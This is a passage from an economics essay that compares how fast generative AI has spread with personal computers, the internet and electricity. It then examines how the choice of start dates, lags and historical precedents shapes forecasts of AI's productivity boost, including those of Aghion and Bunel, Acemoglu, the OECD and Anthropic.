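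The evidence that adoption is speeding up covers many more technologies. Besides Comin and Hobijn's data, an ECB speech of March 2026 illustrated a passage about faster adoption with a chart of average adoption lags for 350 technologies. The chart excludes technologies invented after 2010, to limit the bias towards quick adopters that affects Comin and Hobijn's newest technologies. This makes it more credible than a list of recent successes, but it still measures only adoption. To predict an earlier productivity boom from it, a forecaster has to assume that firms now also reorganise faster once they have the technology. Steam provides little support for that assumption, because for much of its long lag the engines were not yet good enough to be worth reorganising around.

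## Generative AI compared with personal computers and the internet

Generative AI is now the usual example of faster adoption. Appel and colleagues wrote that AI stands out for its "unprecedented adoption speed". They contrasted it with the personal computer (PC), which went on sale to a mass market in 1981 but took about twenty years to reach most American homes. They based this comparison on *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), whose surveys are the main source for most such claims.

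Bick and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They asked workers "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", copying the wording of a question about computers that the Census Bureau had asked occasionally since 1984. About 27 per cent said yes, compared with 25 per cent for computers in 1984. The researchers used the release of the IBM PC in August 1981 as the start date for PCs and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the start date for generative AI. Measured from those dates, AI had taken two years to reach a level that the PC reached in three, and they concluded that the two had spread through workplaces at about the same pace.

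AI's lead over computers was much larger outside work, where 34 per cent of adults used AI, compared with 5 per cent who used computers in 1984. AI also spread faster than the internet, which the researchers date from April 1995, when the American government opened the network to commercial traffic. After two years, about 20 per cent of people used the internet, at work or elsewhere, compared with nearly 40 per cent for AI.

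Online surveys could overstate AI use, because the people who answer them may be unusually comfortable with technology. The researchers compared their results with a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. The Pew survey found that 27 per cent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, close to the 29 per cent in the online survey later that year, so the bias is probably not large.

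They have since revised their finding that AI and the PC spread equally fast at work. The abstract of the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that AI spread faster. The launch dates are unchanged, but the estimates of AI use are higher. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, now put use at work at 33 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 and 31 per cent in the fourth. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 45 per cent.

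The launch dates are less reliable than the survey. Bick and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology had its first mass-market product. They note that the popular Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80 computers went on sale in 1977, and that counting from then would make PC adoption look slower. They preferred 1981 because the IBM PC was the first to sell more than a million units.

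### Three sets of start dates

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, start from those 1977 computers. They divide a technology's early life into three stages: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For computing, these are the microprocessor of 1971, the PCs of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981. For AI, they are AlexNet, the image-recognition program that turned many researchers towards neural networks in 2012; OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, from February 2019; and ChatGPT.

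This count starts with the first usable product, which for the internet is again 1995. In year seven, 45 per cent of employed Americans used generative AI at work. The internet had also reached about that level by year seven, while the PC took sixteen years.

The table repeats the comparison for each pair of dates. Esposito and Zhang give no breakthrough date for the internet, so the last row uses 1983, the year of the communication protocol that Comin and Hobijn use as their starting point. Each cell gives the share of workers using the technology in the survey taken when the technology was closest to AI's present age.

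| Start dates (AI, PC, internet) | Generative AI | PC | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market product (2022, 1981, 1995) | 45 per cent after 3.5 years | 25 per cent after 3 years | 16 per cent after 2.5 years |
| First usable product (2019, 1977, 1995) | 45 per cent after 7 years | 25 per cent after 7 years | 40 per cent after 6.5 years |
| Breakthrough (2012, 1971, 1983) | 45 per cent after 13.5 years | 25 per cent after 13 years | 16 per cent after 15 years |

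AI is well ahead of the PC in every row. It is also far ahead of the internet in the top and bottom rows, but only slightly ahead in the middle row. The PC is ahead of the internet in the top and bottom rows and far behind it in the middle row.

Esposito and Zhang report that internet use at work stayed at 42 per cent from 2001 to 2003, but the two figures seem to cover different groups. *The Digital Workplace*, from the American telecommunications agency NTIA, gives 41.7 per cent for workers aged 25 and over in 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) gives 41.7 per cent for all workers aged 16 and over in 2003, up from 38.3 per cent in 2001. Excluding teenagers and people over 64 from its detailed figures, which brings the group close to the one in the AI surveys, gives 40 per cent in 2001 and 44 per cent in 2003. AI use, at 45 per cent, is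 therefore slightly ahead of internet use even in the middle row, but the surveys differ too much for such a small gap to be reliable.

The 16 per cent for 1997 is also doubtful. *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999) reports that half of American workers used a computer that year and that 17 per cent of those users went on the internet at work, which is about 8 per cent of all workers. The 16 per cent may include people who only used e-mail. Using 8 per cent instead would widen AI's lead without changing any ranking.

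In the surveys that Kominski and Newburger summarise, computer use at work rose from 37 per cent in 1989 to 46 per cent in 1993, reaching AI's present level by 1993. Counting from 1981, 1977 or 1971, the PC therefore took 12, 16 or 22 years to reach that level, while AI took 3.5, 7 or 13.5 years from its corresponding dates. AI was eight or nine years quicker each time, because the two technologies happened to take almost equally long to move from one stage to the next. This difference is safer to cite than the ratio, which varies much more with the start date. AI spread more than three times as fast as the PC counting from the mass-market dates, but only 1.6 times as fast counting from the breakthrough dates.

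AI ranks behind the PC only if their start dates are mismatched. If AI is dated from AlexNet and the PC from IBM's machine, AI took 13.5 years to reach 45 per cent adoption and the PC took 12. This comparison is hard to defend because it includes ten years of laboratory work on AI but leaves out the equivalent work on the PC.

The near-tie with the internet depends on starting the count at GPT-2, which is a weak candidate for a usable product. Anyone with the money could buy an Apple II in 1977 and do their accounts on it. GPT-2 was a research release that wrote plausible but unreliable paragraphs, and very few workers could have used it. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant released in preview in 2021, seems a closer match to the Apple II. Counting from Copilot, AI use reached 45 per cent in about five years, while internet use at work was 26 per cent after the same length of time. Few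 workers in 2021 were programmers, so Copilot was useful to only a small share of them, as home computers were in 1977.

The start date also affects Esposito and Zhang's conclusions about jobs. In their model, AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient, which saves labour at once, while existing businesses need time to find customers for extra output. If the whole gain arrives suddenly, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent. If it is spread over seven years, the pace they infer when they start the count at GPT-2, hours dip by only 0.23 per cent, too little for payroll statistics to detect. They conclude that the flat payroll data up to early 2026 are consistent with either a gradual effect or none.

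Counting from ChatGPT's release would shorten the seven years to about three or four. In the model, if the gain is spread over two years and businesses expand slowly, hours fall by 1.1 to 1.9 per cent, enough to show up as a stall in payrolls. If it is spread over five years or more, the fall never exceeds 1 per cent. Three or four years lies between these cases, so the flat payrolls would be at least some evidence against an effect as large as the one modelled.

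### Workers, households and firms

At home, whether AI spread faster than the internet depends on the start date chosen for AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, found that the share of adults using AI in their private lives passed half in early 2026 and reached 55 per cent by the second quarter. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010), half of households had a computer by 2000 and half used the internet at home by 2001. The internet took a little over six years from 1995 to reach half, while AI took seven years from GPT-2 but just over three from ChatGPT. The PC was the slowest, taking 19 years from 1981 or 23 from 1977.

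These comparisons measure AI by the share of people who use it, but computers and the internet by the share of households that have them. A household counted as having a computer in 1984 even if only one person used it. Kominski and Newburger found that 9 per cent of adults had a computer at home that year, but only about half of those adults used it. Household figures therefore overstate the use of the older technologies relative to AI. Counting people in both cases would probably put AI adoption level with or ahead of the internet's, even when AI's start date is the release of GPT-2.

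Low cost is a large part of the reason people adopted generative AI so quickly outside work. A family that wanted a personal computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and a family that wanted internet access in 1996 needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a phone or a computer. Bick and colleagues reasonably conclude that equal adoption does not mean equal benefit, since people will try something free that they would not have paid for.

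Firms appear to be adopting AI much more slowly. The Census Bureau's survey of businesses found 3.7 per cent using AI in September 2023 and 24 per cent in October 2026, according to Esposito and Zhang. But in November 2025 the Bureau changed its question from whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it had used AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped from about 10 to 17 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two co-authors, attributes the jump to the new wording, because a firm that used AI only for marketing or bookkeeping could now say yes.

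If the change in the question is ignored, adoption appears to have grown 6.5-fold in three years. Linking the two series gives growth of 2.7-fold under the old question and 1.4-fold under the new one, or 3.8-fold overall. That is still fast, but over two fifths of the apparent increase came from changing the question.

Even the Census Bureau's new question may miss much of firms' AI use. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. On average, European firms are five times as likely to report using AI for any purpose as to report using it in production. The St. Louis Fed researchers applied the European pattern to the 7 per cent of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34 per cent used it for any purpose. When the Bureau asked its broader question later that year, 17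 per cent of firms reported using AI. Either the European pattern does not hold in America, or a list of examples reminds managers of tools they would otherwise forget. The researchers lean towards the second explanation. Two longer Census Bureau questionnaires also found higher use, which supports their view.

Another choice is whether to count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at a firm that used AI. These figures can all be true because they measure different things. If one firm with 910 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, only 10 per cent of firms use AI, but 91 per cent of workers are at a firm that does. In America, businesses with at least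 250 employees make up less than 1 per cent of firms but provide 56 per cent of jobs.

Firm size probably explains less of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent than the considerable share Allen attributes to it. The Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted the Bureau's own survey by employment and got 32 per cent, which leaves about 46 points unexplained by firm size. The remaining difference may come from who answers the surveys. The 78 per cent comes from a survey of senior executives, who know more about what their firms do but may also feel pressure to say that they are using AI.

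None of these figures has a good historical match. Esposito and Zhang compare the 24 per cent of firms using AI with the 25 per cent of workers who used computers in 1984. They also compare it with electric motors' share of factory power, which was about a tenth in 1904, eight years after Niagara's electricity reached Buffalo. Counts of firms, people and horsepower can differ widely for the same technology at the same time. Only the worker surveys used nearly the same question for AI and computers, so the claim that AI is spreading faster should rest on them.

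### Any use and intensive use

Those surveys count anyone who uses the technology for work at all. In November 2025, when 41 per cent of workers used generative AI, only 12 per cent had used it every workday in the previous week. Allen cites a Gallup survey from the middle of that year that put daily use at 8 per cent.

Nobody asked workers in 1984 how often they used their computers, so daily use cannot be compared. There is some reason to think computers were used more. Bick and colleagues found that women led men in early computer use at work because so many secretaries and clerks had computers, and a secretary with a word processor may well have used it for most of the day. The 25 per cent figure for computers in 1984 could therefore represent more hours of use than the 45 per cent figure for AI now.

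More workers are using AI, and those who do are using it for more of their work. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent over the same period. If AI users work average hours, they spent an average of about six and a half hours of a forty-hour week using it in the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80 per cent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 per cent have at least half.

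Workers also reported how much longer their work would have taken without AI. The time saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of all work hours. If every saved hour had gone into extra output, AI would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to labour productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary upswing. People may also misjudge the time they save, or not spend it working. Consistent with this, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found only small effects on national productivity and thought that the recent pickup had mostly begun before generative AI spread.

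Generative AI use at work may not keep rising at this pace. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) tracks three recent surveys. Two show continued growth, but one, by Jonathan Hartley and co-authors, shows a decline. Internet use at work slowed abruptly after 2001, rising only about three percentage points in the next two years.

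### A new era or a late phase of computing

All of these comparisons give AI its own start date, but some scholars would not. The best-known alternative comes from the economist Carlota Perez, whose 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* divides modern economic history into five technological revolutions. Each begins with an event that showed what a cheap new technology could do: Richard Arkwright's water-powered cotton mill in 1771, the trial of the *Rocket* steam locomotive in 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. In Perez's scheme, investors first invest heavily in the new industries, usually until a crash. The benefits spread through the rest of the economy in the decades after it.

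Perez has argued that AI is part of the technological revolution that began in 1971 rather than the start of a sixth. If that is right, dating AI from 2012 or 2022 is like dating electricity from the arrival of motors on individual machines. Those motors became common only after the First World War, and productivity surged almost immediately. A forecaster in 1919 who treated them as a new technology and assumed a forty-year lag would have expected the surge in 1959.

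On the late-phase view, any benefit from AI will therefore probably come soon, since the computers, networks and digital records it needs are already in place. This view also weakens the case for a separate AI boom. Counting from 1971, the 26-year lag before computers brought benefits ended in 1997, so the history of lags gives no further guidance on what AI will add.

Perez's own dates could support the opposite conclusion. The five revolutions began 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart, an average of 50. Adding 50 to 1971 gives 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The shortest gap would put a sixth revolution in 2004 and the longest in 2034. Four gaps are too few to base a prediction on, but a new revolution around now would be consistent with the scheme.

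Generative AI's fast adoption doesn't settle whether it is something new or a late phase of computing, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that AI is new. A late phase should also spread quickly, because its users already own the equipment.

A better test is whether AI is a general-purpose technology in its own right, and Carollo and colleagues judge that it is. Their reading is reasonable, but the internet also passed that test, and Perez still counts the internet as part of the computer revolution. How finely to divide history is partly a matter of taste. The choice makes a large difference to forecasts, because AI's payoff lag has just begun if AI is a separate technology but ended in the 1990s if AI is part of the computer revolution.

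### From adoption to a date for the payoff

Adoption figures can be used to forecast AI's productivity boom without choosing a start date, but the result still depends on which technology AI is compared with. Computer use at work reached AI's present level in 1993, four years before 1997, the year used so far to mark the end of the wait for computers' productivity boom. The same wait from spring 2026 would bring AI's boom in 2030. The internet didn't reach that level until 2003, six years after 1997, which would put AI's boom in 2020.

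The more common method is to add a lag to a start date. The grid uses three lags from the history of electricity in American factories. The first is 40 years, David's count from the first power stations. The second is 23 years, from the power line from Niagara to Buffalo in 1896 to the start of the decade of fast growth in 1919. The third is about 10 years, the time energy-intensive industries took to reorganise where cheap power was already available. The new start date is 1956, when the field of artificial intelligence got its name at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

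| AI's start date | 10-year lag | 23-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 1966 | 1979 | 1996 |
| 2012, AlexNet | 2022 | 2035 | 2052 |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 2029 | 2042 | 2059 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 2032 | 2045 | 2062 |

The forecast in the 1956 row has already failed, or nearly so. No AI boom came in 1966 or 1979. American productivity boomed around 1996, but economists credit a large part of that to computers, not AI. The boom counts as a success only if AI and computing are treated as a single technology, and then there is little reason to start in 1956, when computers had been running for a decade. Nobody at the Dartmouth workshop that year had a product that firms could adopt, so 1956 makes more sense as a starting point for forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which count how long researchers have been trying.

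The other start dates give years from 2022 to 2062. The earliest has passed without a boom, which leaves 2029 to 2062. Within these rows, changing the start date moves the forecast by at most ten years, while changing the lag moves it by thirty. So the forecast depends much less on whether AI began with AlexNet or ChatGPT than on which part of electricity's history AI will repeat.

Some cells are also easier to defend than others, because each lag starts from a different stage in a technology's spread. David's forty years start when the public first heard of electric power. The nearest equivalent is AlexNet, which gives 2052. The 23 years start when the technology first became usable for industry, which on Esposito and Zhang's dating matches GPT-2 and gives 2042. The ten years apply to factories that could already buy cheap power. The closest parallel is the period since ChatGPT, when almost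 any office could use AI, which gives 2032. Matching the stages narrows the range of forecasts from forty years to twenty.

The adoption surveys give some reason to prefer the earlier end of that range. Electricity's long delay was mostly the time power took to reach factories, whereas AI has reached nearly half of American workers within four years of ChatGPT's release. Firms still need time to reorganise, and the surveys provide little evidence of how long that will take.

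## Productivity forecasts taken from earlier technology booms

A lag gives the date of a productivity boom but not its size. To forecast the size, economists often take the rise in growth that followed an older technology and assume that AI will bring a similar one. As with lags, they have to choose a technology and a country, but they also have to choose the years in which the boom began and ended and a normal growth rate to compare it with.

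### Electricity in Europe and computers in America

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, based their forecast on two earlier booms. European labour productivity grew by 1.8 per cent a year in 1899–1913 and by 3.1 per cent in 1921–32, a rise of 1.3 percentage points that they attribute to electricity. American labour productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year in 1984–95 and by 2.2 per cent in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread, a rise of 0.8 points. They concluded that AI should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. They expect French productivity to grow by only 0.5 per cent a year without AI, so either figure would more than double that rate.

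Growth then fell in both places, to 1.4 per cent a year in Europe in 1933–38 and 1.0 per cent in America in 2008–17. The table uses these figures to change the end date of each boom.

| Boom | Growth before, per cent a year | Growth during, per cent a year | Boost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe, 1921–32 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Electricity in Europe, 1921–38 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
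| Computers in America, 1996–2007 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Computers in America, 1996–2017 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Using the later end years reduces the electric boost by nearly half and the digital boost by about two thirds. The Depression and the 2008 financial crisis probably explain much of the weak growth in the added years, so the shorter periods may give better estimates of the technologies' own effects. But a forecaster cannot know that the next decade will be free of such shocks.

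Aghion and Bunel start the European boom in 1921, leaving out 1914–20 to avoid the effects of the war and reconstruction. But Europe was still recovering in 1921, so some of the growth they credit to electricity was probably recovery.

The forecast depends even more on which country or region the comparison comes from. Aghion and Bunel used Europe's electricity boom and America's computer boom. Western Europe had computers too, but its productivity growth slowed after the mid-1990s, so a comparison with its digital wave would imply no boost from AI. American electrification could suggest a larger boost, since total factor productivity growth in factories there rose by 4.6 percentage points when they electrified, but factories were only part of the economy. British steam power, which Aghion and Bunel did not use, added at most 0.41 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

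One forecast put the start of AI's productivity boost in 2024, because electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity and machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following written rules, became prominent in the 1990s. But the thirty-year lag fits badly with the forecast's own date of 1921 for the electricity boom, since it implies a starting point of 1891, twelve years after Edison's lamp. In lecture slides on technological waves, Aghion (2025) lists the lamp of 1879 and Werner von Siemens's dynamo of 1866, which came 42 and 55 years before 1921. Adding those lags to the 1990s puts AI's boom in the 2030s or around 2050.

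### When did the computer boom end?

Economists often date the American computer boom to about 1995–2004, a shorter period than Aghion and Bunel's 1996–2007. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey 2026) puts growth in output per hour at roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, compared with Aghion and Bunel's 2.2 per cent for their period. The two figures cannot use the same measure, because productivity would then have had to fall in 2005–07, and it did not. Frey's figure probably covers only businesses, while theirs covers the whole economy.

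The end year also affects Frey's measure. Suppose, in round numbers, that business productivity normally grows by 1.5 per cent a year and that it grew by 3 per cent a year from 1996 to 2004. The average boost is 1.5 percentage points a year if the period measured ends in 2004, 1.1 if it ends in 2007 and 0.6 if it ends in 2017.

The largest of these figures matches a well-known 2023 forecast by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, that generative AI would add roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade. They calculated this from the share of work that AI could do, and supported it with the American booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. By their count, each boom had raised growth by about the same amount for ten years. The computer boom would have looked like a weaker precedent if they had measured it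 up to 2007.

Goldman Sachs has since become more cautious about AI's near-term effect on the economy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reported in October that the bank thought the boost was near its peak and that its economist Jan Hatzius had flagged two major downsides to growth. This boost is probably spending on data centres rather than the ten-year productivity boom of the 2023 forecast. Such spending raises national output while companies are building the centres, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. The newer judgement is therefore little evidence for or against the 2023 forecast.

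Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than the computer boom did, because people have to check more of its output. Computers and the web made it faster to find, store and send information, and spreadsheets did arithmetic reliably. Generative AI writes the text or code itself, and its mistakes can look plausible, so the person checking has to know the subject. Frey calls this a "verification tax". If a lawyer needs four hours to write a motion and AI drafts it in minutes, the lawyer saves about three hours if checking takes one hour, and nothing if it takes four.

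As evidence, Frey compares two studies. In one, customer-support staff, whose answers are easy to judge, became about 14 per cent more productive with AI. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects became about 19 per cent slower with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting.

The second result is now dated because it comes from early-2025 tools, and Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that newer models can complete increasingly long programming tasks. Longer tasks also leave more to check, but in programming, automated tests can do part of the checking. Checking is therefore likely to slow work for longer in law or medicine than in software, which would limit the productivity boost without removing it.

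Whether AI matches computers also depends on the year in which the computer boom is taken to end. A boost of one percentage point a year would fall well short of the 1.5 points up to 2004, as Frey expects, but would exceed the 0.8 points that Aghion and Bunel measured up to 2007. Some of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists may therefore be about the size of the computer boom rather than AI.

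### A light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope

Computers appear on every list of general-purpose technologies, but their productivity boom lasted only about a decade. Baily and colleagues use comparisons with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope to explain why some productivity boosts last longer than others.

The light bulb raised growth only while workplaces were installing it. The dynamo led to further inventions, each of which raised growth temporarily, and these rises overlapped. The dynamo also got better and cheaper, so the productivity level the economy was moving towards kept rising. The compound microscope lowered the cost of making discoveries, which can keep growth higher for as long as people do research.

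To see how far these paths diverge, suppose each technology adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for the first ten years. After that, the light bulb adds nothing to growth. The dynamo's follow-on inventions add half a point a year in the second decade and a quarter of a point in the third. The microscope keeps adding a full point a year. The table shows the level of productivity, where 100 is the level in the same year without the technology.

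| After | Light bulb | Dynamo | Microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 110.5 | 110.5 | 110.5 |
| 20 years | 110.5 | 116.1 | 122.0 |
| 30 years | 110.5 | 119.0 | 134.8 |

After thirty years, the microscope's gain is more than three times the light bulb's. But all three gains are identical for the first ten years, so a forecaster could not tell from a decade of good productivity figures which of the three AI resembles. Most of the forecasts discussed here cover ten years, so they can't be used to answer this question either.

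Baily and colleagues liken generative AI to both the dynamo and the microscope. They base the comparison on signs of wide use, follow-on inventions, continued improvement and use in research rather than on measured growth. They also warn that generative AI may prove no more important than earlier advances in information technology, whose effects are already part of the normal trend. Machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones were all mature by the time Baily and colleagues wrote, yet productivity growth was modest.

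The microscope column depends on a disputed theory. Many economists think that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If so, a one-time improvement in research raises the stock of ideas to a higher level but doesn't make it grow faster forever, so the effect is the same kind as in the light bulb case but arrives more slowly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic. Even in their most extreme scenario, AI's help with research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030. They call this a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

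### Adoption speeds taken from older technologies

Economists at the OECD take only the speed of adoption from history and estimate the rest from evidence about AI. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, start from this product for each industry:

*productivity gain = gain on tasks done with AI × share of tasks exposed to AI × share of firms using AI*

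The forecast uses a productivity gain of 30 per cent on each task, based on the three most precise estimates from studies of workers. Between 50 and 80 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI in finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, compared with about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. The forecast counts firms as adopters only if they use AI in their core business. It assumes that the share of such firms will follow an S-shaped curve until 2034, rising as fast as adoption of electricity, of computers and the internet, or of mobile phones did.

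| Adoption follows | Assumed AI capabilities | Lowest gain in the G7, points a year | Highest gain in the G7, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Language models of 2023 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Computers and the internet | With additional software | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mobile phones | With additional software | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Across the three scenarios, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The industries most exposed to AI produce about a quarter of output in the United States but about 15 per cent in Italy and Japan, where firms are also adopting AI more slowly.

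Using mobile phones instead of electricity as the historical comparison makes the highest gain more than three times as large. But the table overstates the effect of this choice, because the first row also assumes different AI capabilities from the other two. In the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, the share of firms using AI in 2034 ranges from 30 per cent to about 60 per cent. Adoption alone therefore roughly doubles the gain, and better AI accounts for most of the rest. Isolating the effect of the comparison would require a row with slow adoption and better AI.

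The OECD's estimates for the United States have risen. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the same three economists, puts the gain in total factor productivity at up to 0.9 points. The gains could be smaller if AI improves some industries much more than others. If legal advice becomes cheap, people will buy only so much of it, and a growing share of their spending will go to things that AI barely improves, such as haircuts.

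Diane Coyle also argues in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that a technology can transform an economy and then stop driving its growth because it has become so cheap. Electricity generation is now only about 2 per cent of British output, even though almost everything else depends on it.

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to the OECD and G20 countries and adds international trade. If AI spreads as fast as computers and the internet did, annual growth in income per person rises by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. A country that adopts AI slowly still benefits from cheaper imports, but its exporters lose ground to foreign firms that use AI more. The results differ almost tenfold between countries even though the same historical curve is used for all of them. For many countries, the forecast may therefore depend less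 on the choice of precedent than on what the economy produces and how much AI its firms already use.

### Estimates built from tasks

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate uses no earlier boom. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplied four numbers:

*ten-year gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs*

The result was a 0.7 per cent gain in total factor productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. As a second method, Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much.

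| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Effect of this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9 per cent | 60 per cent | 3.0 times larger |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23 per cent | 50 per cent | 2.2 times larger |
| Labour cost saved | 27 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.5 times larger |
| Labour's share of costs | 57 per cent | 57 per cent | None |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 times larger |

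The largest difference, between 19.9 and 60 per cent, comes from how two studies assessed AI, not from history. The study with the lower figure rated whether AI could greatly speed up individual tasks, while the other compared AI with the abilities that jobs require. With the widest range of inputs they thought reasonable, Aghion and Bunel got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points.

The choice of historical trend affects the second input, the 23 per cent. This is the share of computer-vision tasks, such as inspecting products by camera, that American firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. Acemoglu's calculation keeps this share fixed for ten years, which in effect assumes that AI gets no cheaper to use. Aghion and Bunel instead extended a recent trend in which computing costs fell by 22 per cent a year, which raises the share to about 50 per cent. If costs halve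 every year, it rises to about 80 per cent. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, these two higher shares give 0.15 and 0.25 points.

Acemoglu's fixed share of 23 per cent is also roughly the share of firms that, in the OECD's 2024 work, would use AI after ten years if it spread as slowly as electricity. Acemoglu did not use the history of electricity, but someone who did could have arrived at the same number. The OECD's faster path, based on later technologies, reaches 40 per cent and would raise Acemoglu's result to 0.12 points.

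Aghion and Bunel's two methods agree more closely than they first appear to. Their figures from past technology booms are for labour productivity, while their 0.68-point estimate is for total factor productivity. In the OECD's 2024 estimates, labour productivity rises about one and a half times as much as total factor productivity. That ratio would turn 0.68 into about 1.0 points, in the middle of the range from the booms. INSEAD Knowledge compares Aghion's figure of about 0.7 points for AI with 0.8 for information technology and 1.3 for electricity without adjusting for this difference. But the agreement is weak support for either method, because the inputs to the 0.68-point estimate could also have produced a result a tenth as large.

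Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel regard 0.68 as a lower bound because the formula leaves out AI's use in finding new ideas. They also say the formula ignores a possible obstacle, the power of a few large technology companies over data and computing. Treating the figure as a lower bound is therefore optimistic.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues also start from tasks, but they allow for much more capable AI. They describe three scenarios for the United States up to 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year. The size of AI's effect depends mainly on the product of the first three rows of the table.

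| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks within AI's reach in 2030 | 20 per cent | 30 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 123 per cent |
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6 per cent higher | 8.3 per cent higher | 32.4 per cent higher |
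| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4 per cent | 5.4 per cent | 15.4 per cent |

The second row covers diffusion. Its starting value is 10 per cent in mid-2026, based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 imply slower adoption than language models have had so far, partly because earlier technologies spread much more slowly. The sources cited for this slower spread include David's work on the dynamo and Comin and Hobijn's work on adoption lags.

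Changing only this row alters the forecasts considerably. In the substantial scenario, AI does 40 per cent of the work within its reach, and output in 2030 is 8.3 per cent higher than without AI. The gain would be about 4 per cent if AI did 20 per cent of that work, and about 12 per cent if it did 60 per cent. In the extreme scenario, cutting the share from 60 to 20 per cent would reduce the gain from 32 per cent to roughly 10 per cent. Very capable AI that spread slowly would therefore have about the same effect by 2030 as the substantial scenario. These figures are approximate because the full model also allows for new investment and unemployment. Korinek told Michigan Public in September that, however capable AI is, it has no economic effect if nobody uses it.

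History probably does not narrow the range of adoption much. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about the share of suitable work that will be done with AI in 2030. The middle half of the answers ranged from 22 to 61 per cent, almost exactly the range that the three scenarios cover.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares its modest scenario to the internet and says its substantial scenario would be bigger than the internet or the railway. The first comparison depends on how one measures the internet boom. The modest scenario adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2030, whereas Coyle attributes about one percentage point of growth in the late 1990s to broadband internet. By Coyle's figure, an effect the size of the internet's would fall between the modest and substantial scenarios.

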